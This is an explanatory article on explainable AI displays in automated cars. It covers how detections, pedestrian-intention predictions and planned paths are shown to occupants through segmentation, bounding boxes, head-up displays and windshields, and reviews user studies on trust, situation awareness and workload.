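# Explainable AI in automated driving: how vehicles show what they detect, plan and doubt

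## What an automated vehicle computes and what can be shown of it

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. This is hard in automated vehicles because they run several AI models at once and act on the results with people on board. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as any intelligible piece of information, in text, speech or pictures, that gives a reason, or part of one, for an outcome. It sorts the people who need explanations into end users, technical staff such as developers, and regulators. A developer may want full details of a model's inner workings. An occupant, meaning anyone inside the vehicle who sees its display, usually wants to know something simpler, such as whether the car has detected a woman on the kerb and whether it will stop.

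Most displays for occupants answer by drawing something that the vehicle's software has already computed, so the computation is the place to start.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a pedestrian steps towards a crossing as an automated vehicle approaches. The vehicle first collects raw data about her: pixels from its cameras, echoes from its radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and a cloud of points from its lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Meanwhile, it uses satellite positioning and a stored map to locate itself, a step called localisation. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual order of the next steps. The software detects the objects around the vehicle, predicts what they will do, chooses a manoeuvre, works out a trajectory for that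 manoeuvre and sends the trajectory to the controls.

A display could show the camera picture or the lidar points, but the occupant would then see only what reached the sensors, not how the software interpreted it. A pedestrian can be visible in a camera picture that the software has failed to interpret.

Detection is the first stage at which the software produces a definite finding, which is that an object of some class is at some place, such as a pedestrian at the right-hand kerb a certain number of metres ahead. The finding usually comes with a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right. A display can show the pedestrian with a box around her or an icon on a map. Colley and colleagues used semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel of the camera image to a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. They coloured pedestrians and cyclists red,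 other vehicles blue and signposts yellow. A pedestrian turns red if the network labels her pixels correctly and keeps her ordinary colours if it misses her. The missing colour reveals the network's error only if the display colours everything the network finds. If the designers leave out some detections to keep the picture tidy, an uncoloured pedestrian may have been either missed by the network or left out of the display.

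Prediction estimates what other road users will do in the next seconds. For the woman at the kerb, the output could be a probability that she will cross, or a set of paths she might take. Colley and colleagues ran a network that estimates only whether a person intends to cross, because planning depends mainly on that and little on the person's exact route along the pavement. They drew a circle above each person's head, dark blue for someone about to cross, light blue for someone staying on the pavement, and yellow where the intention was unclear. For the other cars they drew a row of arrows along the expected path, shading from blue to pink as the prediction became less certain. They added these arrows by hand in video-editing software because they knew of no method that could predict the cars' paths from camera images alone. When other studies report how people reacted to "the vehicle's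 predictions", those predictions may also have been made by hand.

The vehicle plans in two steps. It first chooses a manoeuvre, here yielding to the pedestrian, and then a trajectory, the exact course and speed for carrying it out. A display could show the manoeuvre as a word or a symbol. The trajectory usually appears as a line or a wide band on the road ahead, and Colley and colleagues used the same hand-made arrows for it as for the other cars. Yielding to the pedestrian changes the vehicle's speed but hardly changes its course, so a path that shows only direction looks much the same whether the car is about to stop or drive on. To show the occupant which it will do, the designer has to end the line at the crossing or mark the braking in some other way.

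The last stage, control, turns the trajectory into commands to the brakes, motor and steering. A display could show these commands as bars or a turning wheel, but by then the occupant can feel the car slowing down. Colley and colleagues drew nothing for this stage.

An end-to-end model replaces this chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a path or steering commands. The network does not have to label a pedestrian or predict a crossing along the way, so a display of either may need another source.

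### Supervise, stand by or ride

How an occupant can use this information depends on their remaining role in the driving. The common reference, SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

At Levels 1 and 2, the person is the driver. The system controls the speed, the steering or both, and the driver must watch the road and step in whenever necessary. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions, and the person becomes what SAE International calls a fallback-ready user. This user doesn't have to watch the road but must take over when the system requests it. They must also react to some failures that may not trigger a request, such as a broken suspension part. At Levels 4 and 5, the person is a passenger,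 and if something goes wrong, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state without help. These two levels differ only in where and when the vehicle can drive.

The use of showing a pedestrian in red therefore depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver who sees that the pedestrian has not turned red has a reason to brake. A Level 3 user may suddenly need the display after a request to take over, to work out what is happening in the street. A Level 4 passenger has no driving task, and the display can inform, reassure or worry them. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) similarly distinguishes vehicles that may hand back control, where the driver needs information for the handover, from Level 5 vehicles, where information may serve mainly trust and comfort.

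The levels describe what people are supposed to do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on, and who still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A car's level can change during a trip because it depends on which feature is switched on. Someone can drive to the motorway, ride along it as a Level 4 passenger and drive again after the exit. If they are asleep when they reach the exit, the vehicle must stop safely by itself.

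Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, find that J3016 is still the prevalent taxonomy but is not clear enough for drivers, manufacturers and policymakers. The research literature is also imprecise about the roles. Omeiza and colleagues place an "auxiliary driver", who can take part in the driving, mainly at Levels 3 and 4, although SAE International classes the person in an engaged Level 4 vehicle as a passenger. Colley and colleagues told participants to imagine a "highly automated vehicle" that brakes, accelerates and steers, which fits every level from 2 upwards, and did not state explicitly whether the person might have to intervene. People who imagine supervising the car may well mean something different when they report trusting it than people who imagine just riding in it.

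### Where the information appears

Such graphics first appeared on head-down displays, which are either the centre screen or the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel. These displays have room for a map-like picture of the surroundings with the vehicle in the middle, but the driver has to look away from the road to read them and then match the small figure on the screen to the person outside.

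A head-up display projects an image into the driver's forward view, so the driver doesn't have to look down, but it can still be cluttered or distracting. Colley and colleagues also note that these displays are small, citing a Volkswagen model with a virtual screen of 217 by 88 millimetres. A pedestrian at the kerb can easily be outside that area, in which case the display can show a symbol for her but cannot mark her where she is.

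An augmented-reality windshield could draw graphics over the real road scene across the whole width of the glass, so that a red highlight lies on the pedestrian and the planned path lies on the road. In 2022, Colley and colleagues described full windshield displays as a future technology, with parallax among the unsolved problems. The glass is close to the occupant's eyes and the pedestrian is far away, so a small head movement is enough to shift the highlight off the pedestrian. Two people sitting side by side would each need a different image. Researchers avoid these problems by simulating the windshield. Colley and colleagues filmed a ride through the German city of Ulm with a phone held at the passenger seat, then added the graphics to the video.

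Light strips convey much less information. A band of lamps across the dashboard can light up in the direction of a pedestrian, and its colour can indicate urgency or doubt. Colley and colleagues decided not to use one because two pedestrians at the same angle from the car would light up the same part of the strip. Seat vibration conveys even less, since it can alert an occupant but gives hardly any idea of what is outside. But both reach people who are looking elsewhere. Kunze and colleagues, whose work Colley and colleagues review, combined a light strip with a vibrating seat to signal the automation's uncertainty because they reasoned that a gauge in the instrument cluster would add to the driver's workload.

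### Trust and situation awareness

Researchers mostly judge these displays by how they affect trust and the occupant's understanding of the situation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, provides the usual definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions hold for someone in a car approaching a crossing. The review also gave researchers much of their reason for visualising the processing chain. Colley and colleagues single out its advice to designers to "show the process and algorithms of the automation by revealing intermediate results".

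Calling trust an attitude separates it from reliance, which is what people do with the automation. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They write, "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so isn't worth the trouble. The gap between trust and reliance is wider in a driverless car, where a passenger who loses trust halfway through the ride can do little except ask the vehicle to stop.

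Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") falls short of them. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours while the crew failed to intervene, and then ran aground. Their example of undertrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers altogether. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies the idea to driving, where a driver with too little trust keeps hold of the wheel even if the automation would drive more safely.

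Lee and See add two finer distinctions that suit displays of the processing chain. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes, for instance between a clear afternoon and heavy rain. Specificity is whether that trust applies to particular parts of the system. An occupant could reasonably trust a vehicle to detect pedestrians but doubt its predictions of what they will do next, and a display that shows detections and predictions separately gives the occupant a basis for doing so.

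It follows that a trust score alone can never show calibration. Somebody also has to establish how good the vehicle is, and compare.

Situation awareness has a looser definition. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 systematic reviews of the subject and found that all of them referred to the three-level model that the psychologist Mica Endsley published in 1995. Level one is perceiving what is around, such as a person at the kerb. Level two is understanding what it means, in this case that she wants to cross and the car has to give way. Level three is projecting what comes next, which is that she will be on the road in two seconds and the car should be slowing by then. Critics of the model, as Moens and colleagues report, object that these processes are intertwined rather than separate steps. If they are right, a designer cannot assume that each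 graphic of the vehicle's detection, prediction or planning supports the matching level of the occupant's awareness, even though the two sequences are similar.

### Three questionnaires

Many studies use the same few instruments. To measure trust, many researchers use a 19-item questionnaire by the psychologist Moritz Körber, which is reproduced in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). People rate how far they agree with each statement on a five-point scale. Two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", concern trust directly. The rest cover factors that Körber thinks influence trust: the system's reliability, how understandable and predictable it is, its developers' intentions, familiarity with similar systems, and a person's general readiness to trust machines.

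Researchers often use only part of Körber's scale. Colley and colleagues used the two items directly about trust and the four on understandability, including "I was able to understand why things happened." People who agree with that statement feel that they understood, but their explanation may be wrong. Körber defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, but none of the 19 items is about vulnerability, and the reviewers at the HRI Scale Database judge that the final items do not capture trust as he defined it.

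The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, began as a tool for pilots. Stojmenova Pečečnik and Jakus, in *Translation of Situation Awareness Rating Technique Questionnaire in Slovenian*, a paper from 2025, describe the version in use for driving. After the task, people give ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three concern the demand on attention (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was). Four concern the supply of attention (alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity), and three concern understanding (the quantity and quality of the information, and familiarity with the situation). With each group summed, the score is

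SA = U − (D − S)

where U is understanding, D demand and S supply. The lowest possible result is 3 − (21 − 4) = −14 and the highest is 21 − (3 − 28) = 46.

With this formula, a display can raise a participant's situation awareness score even if they notice nothing more about the street. If a tidy graphic makes the crossing look simpler, and a participant therefore rates its complexity at 3 instead of 5, their score rises by two points, though no item tests whether they saw the pedestrian.

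Studies usually measure mental workload, the effort a task takes, with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. NASA describes it as a subjective tool with six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score is a weighted average of the six. Short forms are common here too. Colley and colleagues used only the mental subscale, on which participants rated from 1 to 20 how much thinking and perceiving the task required. "Workload" in a display study can therefore mean a single rating.

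All three instruments record opinions, not behaviour. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests knowledge. The experimenter freezes a simulation, asks the participant about the scene and checks the answers against what was really there. Moens and colleagues suggest it as current best practice because it has the most extensive evidence of validity, though they note that it is cumbersome. To measure reliance, researchers have to watch what people do, such as where they look, when they take over and whether they leave the system on. A questionnaire would not show that a driver who gave "I trust the system" the full five points had kept a foot hovering over the brake at every crossing.

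## Displays of detected objects and segmented scenes

Designers display a vehicle's detections so that an occupant can compare them with what is in the street. But the detections go through several filters that the occupant never sees, and the form of the display affects which of the software's mistakes stay visible.

### Four forms of drawing

A bounding box is a rectangle around a detected object, with a colour or label showing the object's class. Boxes are easy to see even around small, distant objects, but they also enclose anything else within the rectangle. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that when several pedestrians stand inside one box, a viewer may not know whether the vehicle has identified all of them or only one.

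Coloured segmentation follows the object's outline. Semantic segmentation records only classes, so two pedestrians who overlap in the picture merge into one patch of colour. Instance segmentation assigns pixels to individual objects, and panoptic segmentation records both class and object. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) reviewed 157 papers on segmentation for automated driving and found example images in 50 of them, but no common colour scheme. Most used colours similar to those of Cityscapes, a large dataset of annotated street scenes. Developers of segmentation networks care about how many pixels are labelled correctly, and they colour the pictures mainly for demonstration.

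This colouring marks the pixels that the network assigned to the pedestrian. Brandt and colleagues call it "saliency mapping" and argue that it shows which pixels the algorithm used to identify an object, but the network may have relied on others, such as those showing the stripes of the crossing under her feet. A saliency map in the usual sense marks the regions that most influenced the output and requires a separate calculation.

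Icons and highlights omit an object's outline. An icon on a small head-up display needs only the object's class and perhaps its rough direction, while an arrow or spotlight on a windshield marks one object in the scene. An icon for "pedestrian, right" is quick to read, but if two people are standing on the right, it doesn't show which one the vehicle has detected.

Some production cars show a rendered miniature on the centre screen, which is a small three-dimensional scene of the surroundings with stock models for cars and people. It can include traffic behind the car and other things the occupant can't easily see. But it contains no camera picture, so a pedestrian the software has missed doesn't appear at all, and the occupant has to compare the screen with the street to notice. In an overlay on the real scene, the same pedestrian would still be visible but not highlighted in colour.

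### From scored detections to a picture

A detector's raw output is messier than any of these drawings. For each camera frame the network proposes a number of candidates, each with a class, a position and a confidence score, and the display draws only those that score above some threshold. Take an invented street with eight road users in it. The detector proposes ten candidates:

| Candidate | Score | Really there? |
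|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 0.98 | yes |
| Oncoming van | 0.94 | yes |
| Woman at the kerb | 0.88 | yes |
| Parked car | 0.81 | yes |
| Cyclist half hidden by the parked car | 0.66 | yes |
| "Pedestrian" on a bus-shelter poster | 0.58 | no |
| Child between parked cars | 0.47 | yes |
| "Car" reflected in a shop window | 0.41 | no |
| Man in a dark coat in the shade | 0.32 | yes |
| "Pedestrian" that is a litter bin | 0.22 | no |

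Seven of the ten are real. The eighth road user, someone on a scooter, produces no candidate at all. What the occupant sees then depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Real objects drawn | Phantoms drawn | Real objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Engineers measure this trade-off with precision, the share of drawn objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that are drawn. At a threshold of 0.7, precision is 4/4 (100%) and recall is 4/8 (50%). At 0.3, precision drops to 7/9 (78%) and recall rises to 7/8 (88%). Any threshold low enough to draw the child also draws the figure on the poster, which scored higher, and the scooter is missing at every threshold.

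*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023), a study of take-over requests, cites earlier research which found that false alarms and misses both reduce trust in automated systems. These errors have different consequences for the display than for the driving software. A falsely detected pedestrian clutters the screen, but it can be fatal if the planner misses a child. An engineer might therefore let the planner react to any detection with a confidence score above 0.3 and have the screen draw only those above 0.5. If a child between parked cars scored 0.4, the car would slow down but the display would not show the child.

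The software applies the threshold to each frame separately, and scores vary between frames. Suppose the child scores 0.47, 0.55, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.58 in five frames. With a threshold of 0.5, the outline appears in the second frame, disappears in the fourth and returns in the fifth. To prevent this flicker, the software tracks objects. It estimates where each object should be in the next frame, matches new detections to those positions and treats a match as the same object. A designer can then use two thresholds, such as 0.5 for an object to appear and 0.4 for it to disappear. The child's outline would then appear in the second frame and stay on through the fifth.

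Steadying the display adds delay. Many trackers require several detections in a row before they treat an object as real. If the tracker needs three and the camera delivers ten frames a second, the object appears 0.2 seconds after its first detection, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres in that time. Averaging the positions over several frames stops a box from trembling, but the box may then trail behind a fast cyclist. A tracker can also retain an object through a gap in detections, so when a pedestrian walks behind a van, the display may keep drawing her for a moment at an estimated position.

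Designers must also choose which objects to display. In 2021, Colley and colleagues chose pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signposts, following earlier work on which objects matter most in traffic. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* compared realistic and segmented views in two user studies on remote driving. Colouring only selected types of object commonly supported hazard perception and situation awareness as well as a realistic view did, and sometimes better.

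The selection can also differ between occupants. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) gave a windshield display 16 adjustable parameters. One switches the segmentation on or off, another sets its opacity between 10% and 100%, and another adds cars hidden behind buildings. For some of the 74 participants, an algorithm proposed settings, collected ratings of trust, perceived safety, mental load and appearance, and then proposed new settings. The algorithm optimized only these ratings, so it did not favour displays that make mistakes easy to spot. At 10% opacity, for example, it could be hard to see whether a pedestrian is coloured at all.

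### What an undrawn object can mean

A display may show no mark on a dog sitting at the kerb for three reasons. The vehicle may have failed to detect the dog, either because the network proposed no candidate or because the score was too low. The vehicle may have detected the dog, but the software filtered it out as irrelevant to the route. Or the display may never draw animals, in which case the vehicle may have located the dog accurately and be ready to brake. A supervising driver should get ready to brake in the first case and has no particular reason to in the other two, but the display looks the same in all three.

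Colley and colleagues expected people to assume that a car had not detected an object if its display did not highlight it, and the first of their two 2021 studies suggests that people do assume this. In this online study, 32 people each watched five videos of about 50 seconds, all showing the same ride through a simulated city. One video had no colouring. Two showed the colours on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, and two showed them directly on the objects, as if on an augmented-reality windshield. For each display, one version coloured only moving road users and the other also coloured signposts.

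The simulated car drove the same way every time, but people rated its ability to recognise static objects significantly lower when the tablet or windshield display coloured only moving objects than when the windshield display also coloured signposts. They mistook a design decision for a flaw in the car's recognition. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake by telling people that the vehicle tries to detect the objects in the scene and that the videos show this detection. Someone who knows that the display never colours signs might judge the car differently.

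A designer could reduce the ambiguity by drawing more, such as a faint grey outline around everything the vehicle has detected but classified as irrelevant. This adds clutter, which occupants don't always want. In the second Ulm study, three participants asked for the signposts to be removed. A designer could also show where the vehicle is able to detect anything. The 2026 display by Colley, Jansen and their co-authors can mark the area for which the car receives data by radio from other vehicles and roadside equipment. If the display shows nothing on a stretch of road inside that area, that is at least some evidence that the stretch is empty.

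### Colouring a simulated and a real street

The remaining results of the first Ulm study favoured colour on the windshield. Participants scored 19.56 on the situation awareness questionnaire SART when moving objects and signposts were both coloured there, compared with 16.25 with no colouring. Trust was 5.17, compared with 4.65 for the equivalent tablet version and 4.29 for no colouring. The difference from the tablet was significant, but the difference from no colouring just missed the usual cut-off (p = 0.051). Mental load was lower with the windshield than with the tablet. Adding the signposts raised usability ratings on the windshield and lowered them on the tablet. Colley and colleagues attributed this to the extra work of matching every figure on the tablet to something outside.

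The colouring in that simulation was perfect, however, because the software that drew the street already had the position of every object. For the second study, the team filmed a three-and-a-half-minute ride through the centre of Ulm from the passenger seat and used a real segmentation network, Panoptic-DeepLab, to colour moving objects and signposts in the film. The colours flickered and were sometimes wrong, and the researchers deliberately left the flicker in. Each of 41 new participants watched the film with and without the colours.

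| Average rating | Without colours | With colours | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (SART) | 16.61 | 21.02 | yes (p = 0.002) |
| Trust | 3.31 | 3.32 | no |
| Mental effort | 8.05 | 8.85 | no |
| Usability | 68.11 | 66.89 | no |

The gain in situation awareness came from the SART questionnaire's items on understanding and the supply of attention. A higher SART score does not necessarily mean that participants saw more of the pedestrians, and nobody tested whether they did.

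Average trust did not change, which could mean that the colours did not affect anyone's trust, or that some participants gained trust while others lost it. One participant wrote, "The visualization made me realize, how bad the recognition still works", and added that their trust had been higher without it, and too high. Yet on average, participants rated the car's recognition abilities higher with the visualization than without it, even though it showed the car's mistakes. Another participant wanted only outlines, with as little flicker as possible.

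It is also hard to say how good the network was in the way that matters to an occupant. Its reported score, over 80% on Cityscapes, is a mean "intersection over union". For each class, this is

IoU = correctly labelled pixels / (labelled pixels + true pixels − correctly labelled pixels)

If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the network labels 90 pixels as pedestrian, 85 of them correctly, the result is 85/105, or 81%. The measure counts pixels rather than people, so if someone close to the camera covers 10,000 pixels and someone far away covers 100, the network can miss the distant person altogether and lose only about 1% of the score.

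### Miniatures, avatars and highlights

In *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues (2017) compared a display of a miniature world with one of a cartoon chauffeur. Thirty people sat in a Volkswagen Passat parked in a garage, with films of city driving projected onto the wall ahead. A simulated head-up display appeared above the bonnet. In one seven-minute ride, it showed the miniature world, with symbols for nearby objects, traffic lights and dangers. In another, the chauffeur looked at the same objects and lights and switched on the indicator before turning. A third display, used for comparison, showed only indicator arrows. The researchers expected people to trust the chauffeur most, since they are used to being driven by other people.

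Right after each ride, trust averaged 2.9 for the miniature, 2.7 for the chauffeur and 2.4 for the arrows on a scale from 0 to 4, but these differences were not significant. They became significant only at the end, when participants rated all three side by side. Participants then trusted the miniature more than the arrows (p < 0.001) and the chauffeur (p = 0.024), and the chauffeur more than the arrows (p = 0.039). Only the first of these results passes the stricter cut-off of about 0.017 that is usual for three comparisons. The evidence for perceived safety is firmer, because the miniature also scored significantly higher than the arrows right after the rides.

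When asked which display they would want in their own car, 18 people chose the miniature, six chose the chauffeur, four chose the arrows, and two wanted none. Some said they felt safe when a display showed a clear understanding of the situation, while others said they felt safer without a display.

The researchers had animated the miniature themselves to match the films, without using a detector, so it could look competent regardless of what a real car would have detected. The study is decent evidence that people like a tidy model of the street, but an experiment with films in a garage can't show whether the extra trust would be deserved.

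The best way to highlight an object within a driving scene seems to depend on the scene. *Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Peillard and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies with prerecorded videos, one of which compared bounding boxes, spotlights, pointing arrows, a zoomed view, segmentation and no highlight in five driving scenes. Boxes and spotlights worked better where an object was partly hidden or ambiguous. This is probably because segmentation can colour only the visible part of a half-hidden cyclist, which may be a thin strip, while a box or spotlight is large enough to notice.

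Another of their studies compared ways to display predictions. Showing a single predicted path improved trust and perceived safety the most, while showing several possible destinations seemed less clear and less helpful. In the remaining study, they displayed the time until the car would reach an object, either at a fixed place on the screen or attached to the object in the scene. Attaching it to the object significantly improved trust, perceived safety and how easily people could detect the object.

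Other comparisons found little difference between forms of display. Brandt and colleagues showed 114 people seven scenes in which an automated vehicle had stopped because it could not continue. The participants acted as remote assistants, who help such vehicles from a control room, rather than as occupants. One group saw boxes, one saw coloured objects, one saw both and one saw neither. On a five-point scale, the groups' average ratings of understanding and predictability ranged only from 3.08 to 3.18, and trust from 3.14 to 3.23. Situation awareness did not differ significantly in any scene. A game engine generated the boxes and colours without errors, and the participants were not told how to interpret them.

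Colley, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, tested augmented reality, a head-up display and light bands with 20 people in virtual reality. All four designs raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display, with hardly any significant differences between them.

A mark's position may matter more than its shape. Participants in the Ulm study preferred colours on the objects to colours on a tablet, and those in Tran and colleagues' study did better with information attached to the object than fixed on the screen. But both studies used videos, which don't reproduce the parallax of a real windshield.

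### Checking the vehicle against the road

The main argument for these displays is that they let people check the vehicle. Colley and colleagues (2021) wrote that users can directly perceive wrong categories and rapid changes, so the errors themselves signal uncertainty and help to calibrate trust. This requires the occupant to be looking at the road and the error to be visible in the display, but some errors aren't visible. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) give a cyclist classified as a pedestrian as a typical segmentation error. Their own display colours cyclists and pedestrians the same red, so occupants can't detect this error from the colour.

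Participants in the first Ulm study also estimated how far away the car could recognise objects, a question with a known answer, which is rare in this literature. The true distance was 35 metres, and the average guesses were about 30 metres for moving objects and 35 for static ones. The guesses did not differ significantly between the versions with colours and the version without any, so people seem to have come up with a sensible figure on their own.

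*Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* (Woide, Colley and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of letting people check what the car detects. Twenty-eight people rode in a driving simulator through fog that cut visibility to 50 metres. The automated car could see through the fog with a simulated radar, and four times it set out to overtake a slower vehicle on a country road. Participants could reject the manoeuvre by braking, and were told to do so whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. For half of them, the centre screen showed a bird's-eye view of the road's course and any other traffic. In both groups, some participants met oncoming vehicles during the drive and others met none.

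People who had the bird's-eye view and met oncoming traffic could watch a vehicle appear on the screen and then come out of the fog at the expected moment. They rejected five of 28 overtakings (18%), compared with an average of 68% in the other three groups. The bird's-eye view did not help without oncoming traffic to test it on. In that case, people with the view trusted the car less and felt more in conflict with it than people without the view.

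An empty lane on a screen is ambiguous in the same way as the unmarked dog. Before the drive, participants had learned that the car could not detect vehicles beyond the range of its sensors or in the shadow of another vehicle. Those who never saw an oncoming car on the display could not tell whether the lane was clear or the system had failed to detect traffic in it. Woide and colleagues similarly suggest that these drivers came to believe the car could not detect oncoming traffic. The display had shown the vehicle in front correctly throughout, but that did not reassure them about the other lane. Each group had only seven people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

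The display in Woide and colleagues' experiment was correct throughout and showed no nonexistent vehicles, although Jansen and colleagues cite the experiment for the claim that showing such vehicles undermines trust. It seems plausible that nonexistent vehicles would lower trust once people noticed them, but this experiment did not test that.

The experiment also did not test whether people catch mistakes. The automation always avoided accidents, so nobody needed to reject an overtaking maneuver, and the group that could check the display was right to relax. A driver who has seen the display be correct three times might relax just as much if it is wrong the fourth time.

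The check also came too late to help with the manoeuvre. If both cars drive at the speed limit of 100 km/h, they close the last 50 metres in 0.9 seconds. Confirming that the display was right about an oncoming car still gives the driver a reason to believe it next time, which is why Woide and colleagues recommend showing the bird's-eye view all the time, not only when the car is about to overtake.

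The same difficulty affects every display of things the occupant can't see, which are the things an occupant would most like to know about. *AR4CAD*, a taxonomy of augmented-reality displays for connected driving, includes the positions of cars hidden behind buildings, as reported by sensors that monitor the road. An occupant can confirm such a car only when it drives into view. If it never does, the occupant can't tell whether it parked, turned off or was a false detection.

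## Displays of predicted movements and the planned path

An occupant can check a predicted movement more easily than the presence of a hidden car, because the movement either happens or doesn't within a few seconds. If an icon marks a woman at the kerb as about to cross, the occupant only has to watch whether she does. Many displays draw the vehicle's own planned path in the same style as these predictions, although the path shows what the vehicle intends to do, not what it expects others to do.

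### Predictions and plans

A vehicle's prediction of what someone else will do can be wrong. If it predicts that a pedestrian will cross and she turns to look in a shop window instead, its software has made a mistake. The vehicle can change its own plan, however, so a departure from the displayed path is not necessarily a mistake. For example, a line on the windshield may run straight past the crossing, but the car stops because a child runs into the road. The line was correct until the child appeared, and following it after that would have been dangerous.

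A mismatch between the display and later events therefore doesn't count against a plan in the way it counts against a prediction. A car can also exactly follow a bad path, such as one that leads into the lane for oncoming traffic. The display could then help a supervising driver a lot, because the line showing the path enters the wrong lane a second or two before the car does. A passenger who cannot intervene can use the line only to see which way the car is about to go.

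The planner used in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) first calculates a rough trajectory from models of how drivers behave, then adjusts it for comfort, within the limits of safety and of how a car can physically move. It has to account for where other cars will be, so a wrong prediction can distort the planned path. An occupant who sees only the path may notice that it looks odd, but can't tell whether the error came from detection, prediction or planning.

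Colley and colleagues also coloured the planned path by certainty, and told participants that the colour showed how certain the vehicle was of where it would drive. This is presumably the chance that the vehicle will keep to its plan, which is a much stranger thing to show someone than the chance that a prediction of another car's path is right. One participant wrote that the colour made them doubt whether the car could do the driving at all.

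### Six possible paths and one line

The same experiment used a neural network to predict where other vehicles would go. For each vehicle, the network takes a synthetic image of the surroundings centred on that vehicle and predicts six possible paths over the next three seconds. It also estimates the probability of each path and the uncertainty of the vehicle's position along it. Colley and colleagues drew only the most probable path for each vehicle to avoid clutter.

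An invented example shows what this leaves out. An oncoming car approaches a junction, where a left turn would take it across the occupant's lane:

| Hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|
| Straight on at a steady speed | 0.34 |
| Left turn, cutting the corner | 0.24 |
| Left turn, taking it wide | 0.19 |
| Left turn after slowing down | 0.14 |
| Straight on, braking | 0.06 |
| Right turn | 0.03 |

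The display draws a straight path for the oncoming car because that is the single most probable hypothesis. But the probabilities of the three left turns add up to 0.57, so by the network's estimate the oncoming car is more likely than not to turn across the occupant's lane. If the planner takes this into account and brakes, the occupant feels their own car slow down for a vehicle that the display shows staying out of the way.

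Shading the line from blue to red can show that the prediction becomes less certain further ahead, but it can't show a second path leading somewhere else. The line can also swing from one road to another when the network's estimate changes only a little, for example when the probability of the first left turn rises from 0.24 to 0.35 in the next frame.

Designers still have a reason to draw a single path, because Tran and colleagues' participants responded better to one path than to several possible destinations. But single paths are often wrong. On Argoverse, a dataset of more than 300,000 recorded traffic situations, Colley and colleagues' predictor had an average error of 4.19 metres at the end of the path and a miss rate of 0.63, where a miss is a predicted end point more than two metres, or about a car's width, from the true one. Colley and colleagues don't say whether these figures describe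 the likeliest path or the best of several. If they describe the likeliest path, 63% of the lines would end in the wrong place by that measure. An occupant would not notice all of these errors, because a car that brakes earlier than predicted is still on the line, only further back.

### Icons, lines, cones and arrows

Displays usually treat pedestrians differently from cars. An icon with two or three states can be enough to show whether a pedestrian will cross. A car can drive on, stop, turn left or right, or turn round, so Colley and colleagues prefer to draw its path.

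The company Perceptive Automata showed a pedestrian's intention to cross as a row of bars, next to an eye symbol that opened wider the more aware the pedestrian seemed to be of the car. Hyungil Kim and colleagues projected a "virtual shadow" onto the ground where they expected the pedestrian to walk. They tested it outdoors with people driving manually and compared it with a message that read "BRAKE". Both made drivers stop further from the pedestrian, but the message also made them brake harder than necessary.

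The circles and signs that the Ulm researchers put over pedestrians' heads don't have a fixed colour code. In the 2022 experiment by Colley and colleagues, yellow meant that the pedestrian's intention was unclear. Jansen and colleagues adopted these visualizations in 2025, but in their figure caption yellow means that the person is about to cross. An occupant who confused the two meanings would mistake a pedestrian who is about to cross for one whose intention is unclear, or the reverse.

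The 2023 paper compares three shapes for showing vehicle paths. A plain line shows the direction. A double line follows the two edges of the vehicle, so it also shows how much room the vehicle needs. A cone widens with distance to show that the vehicle could deviate to either side. The researchers rejected blurred lines because people might see the blur as a sign of immature technology, and lines of varying thickness because they cluttered scenes with many cars.

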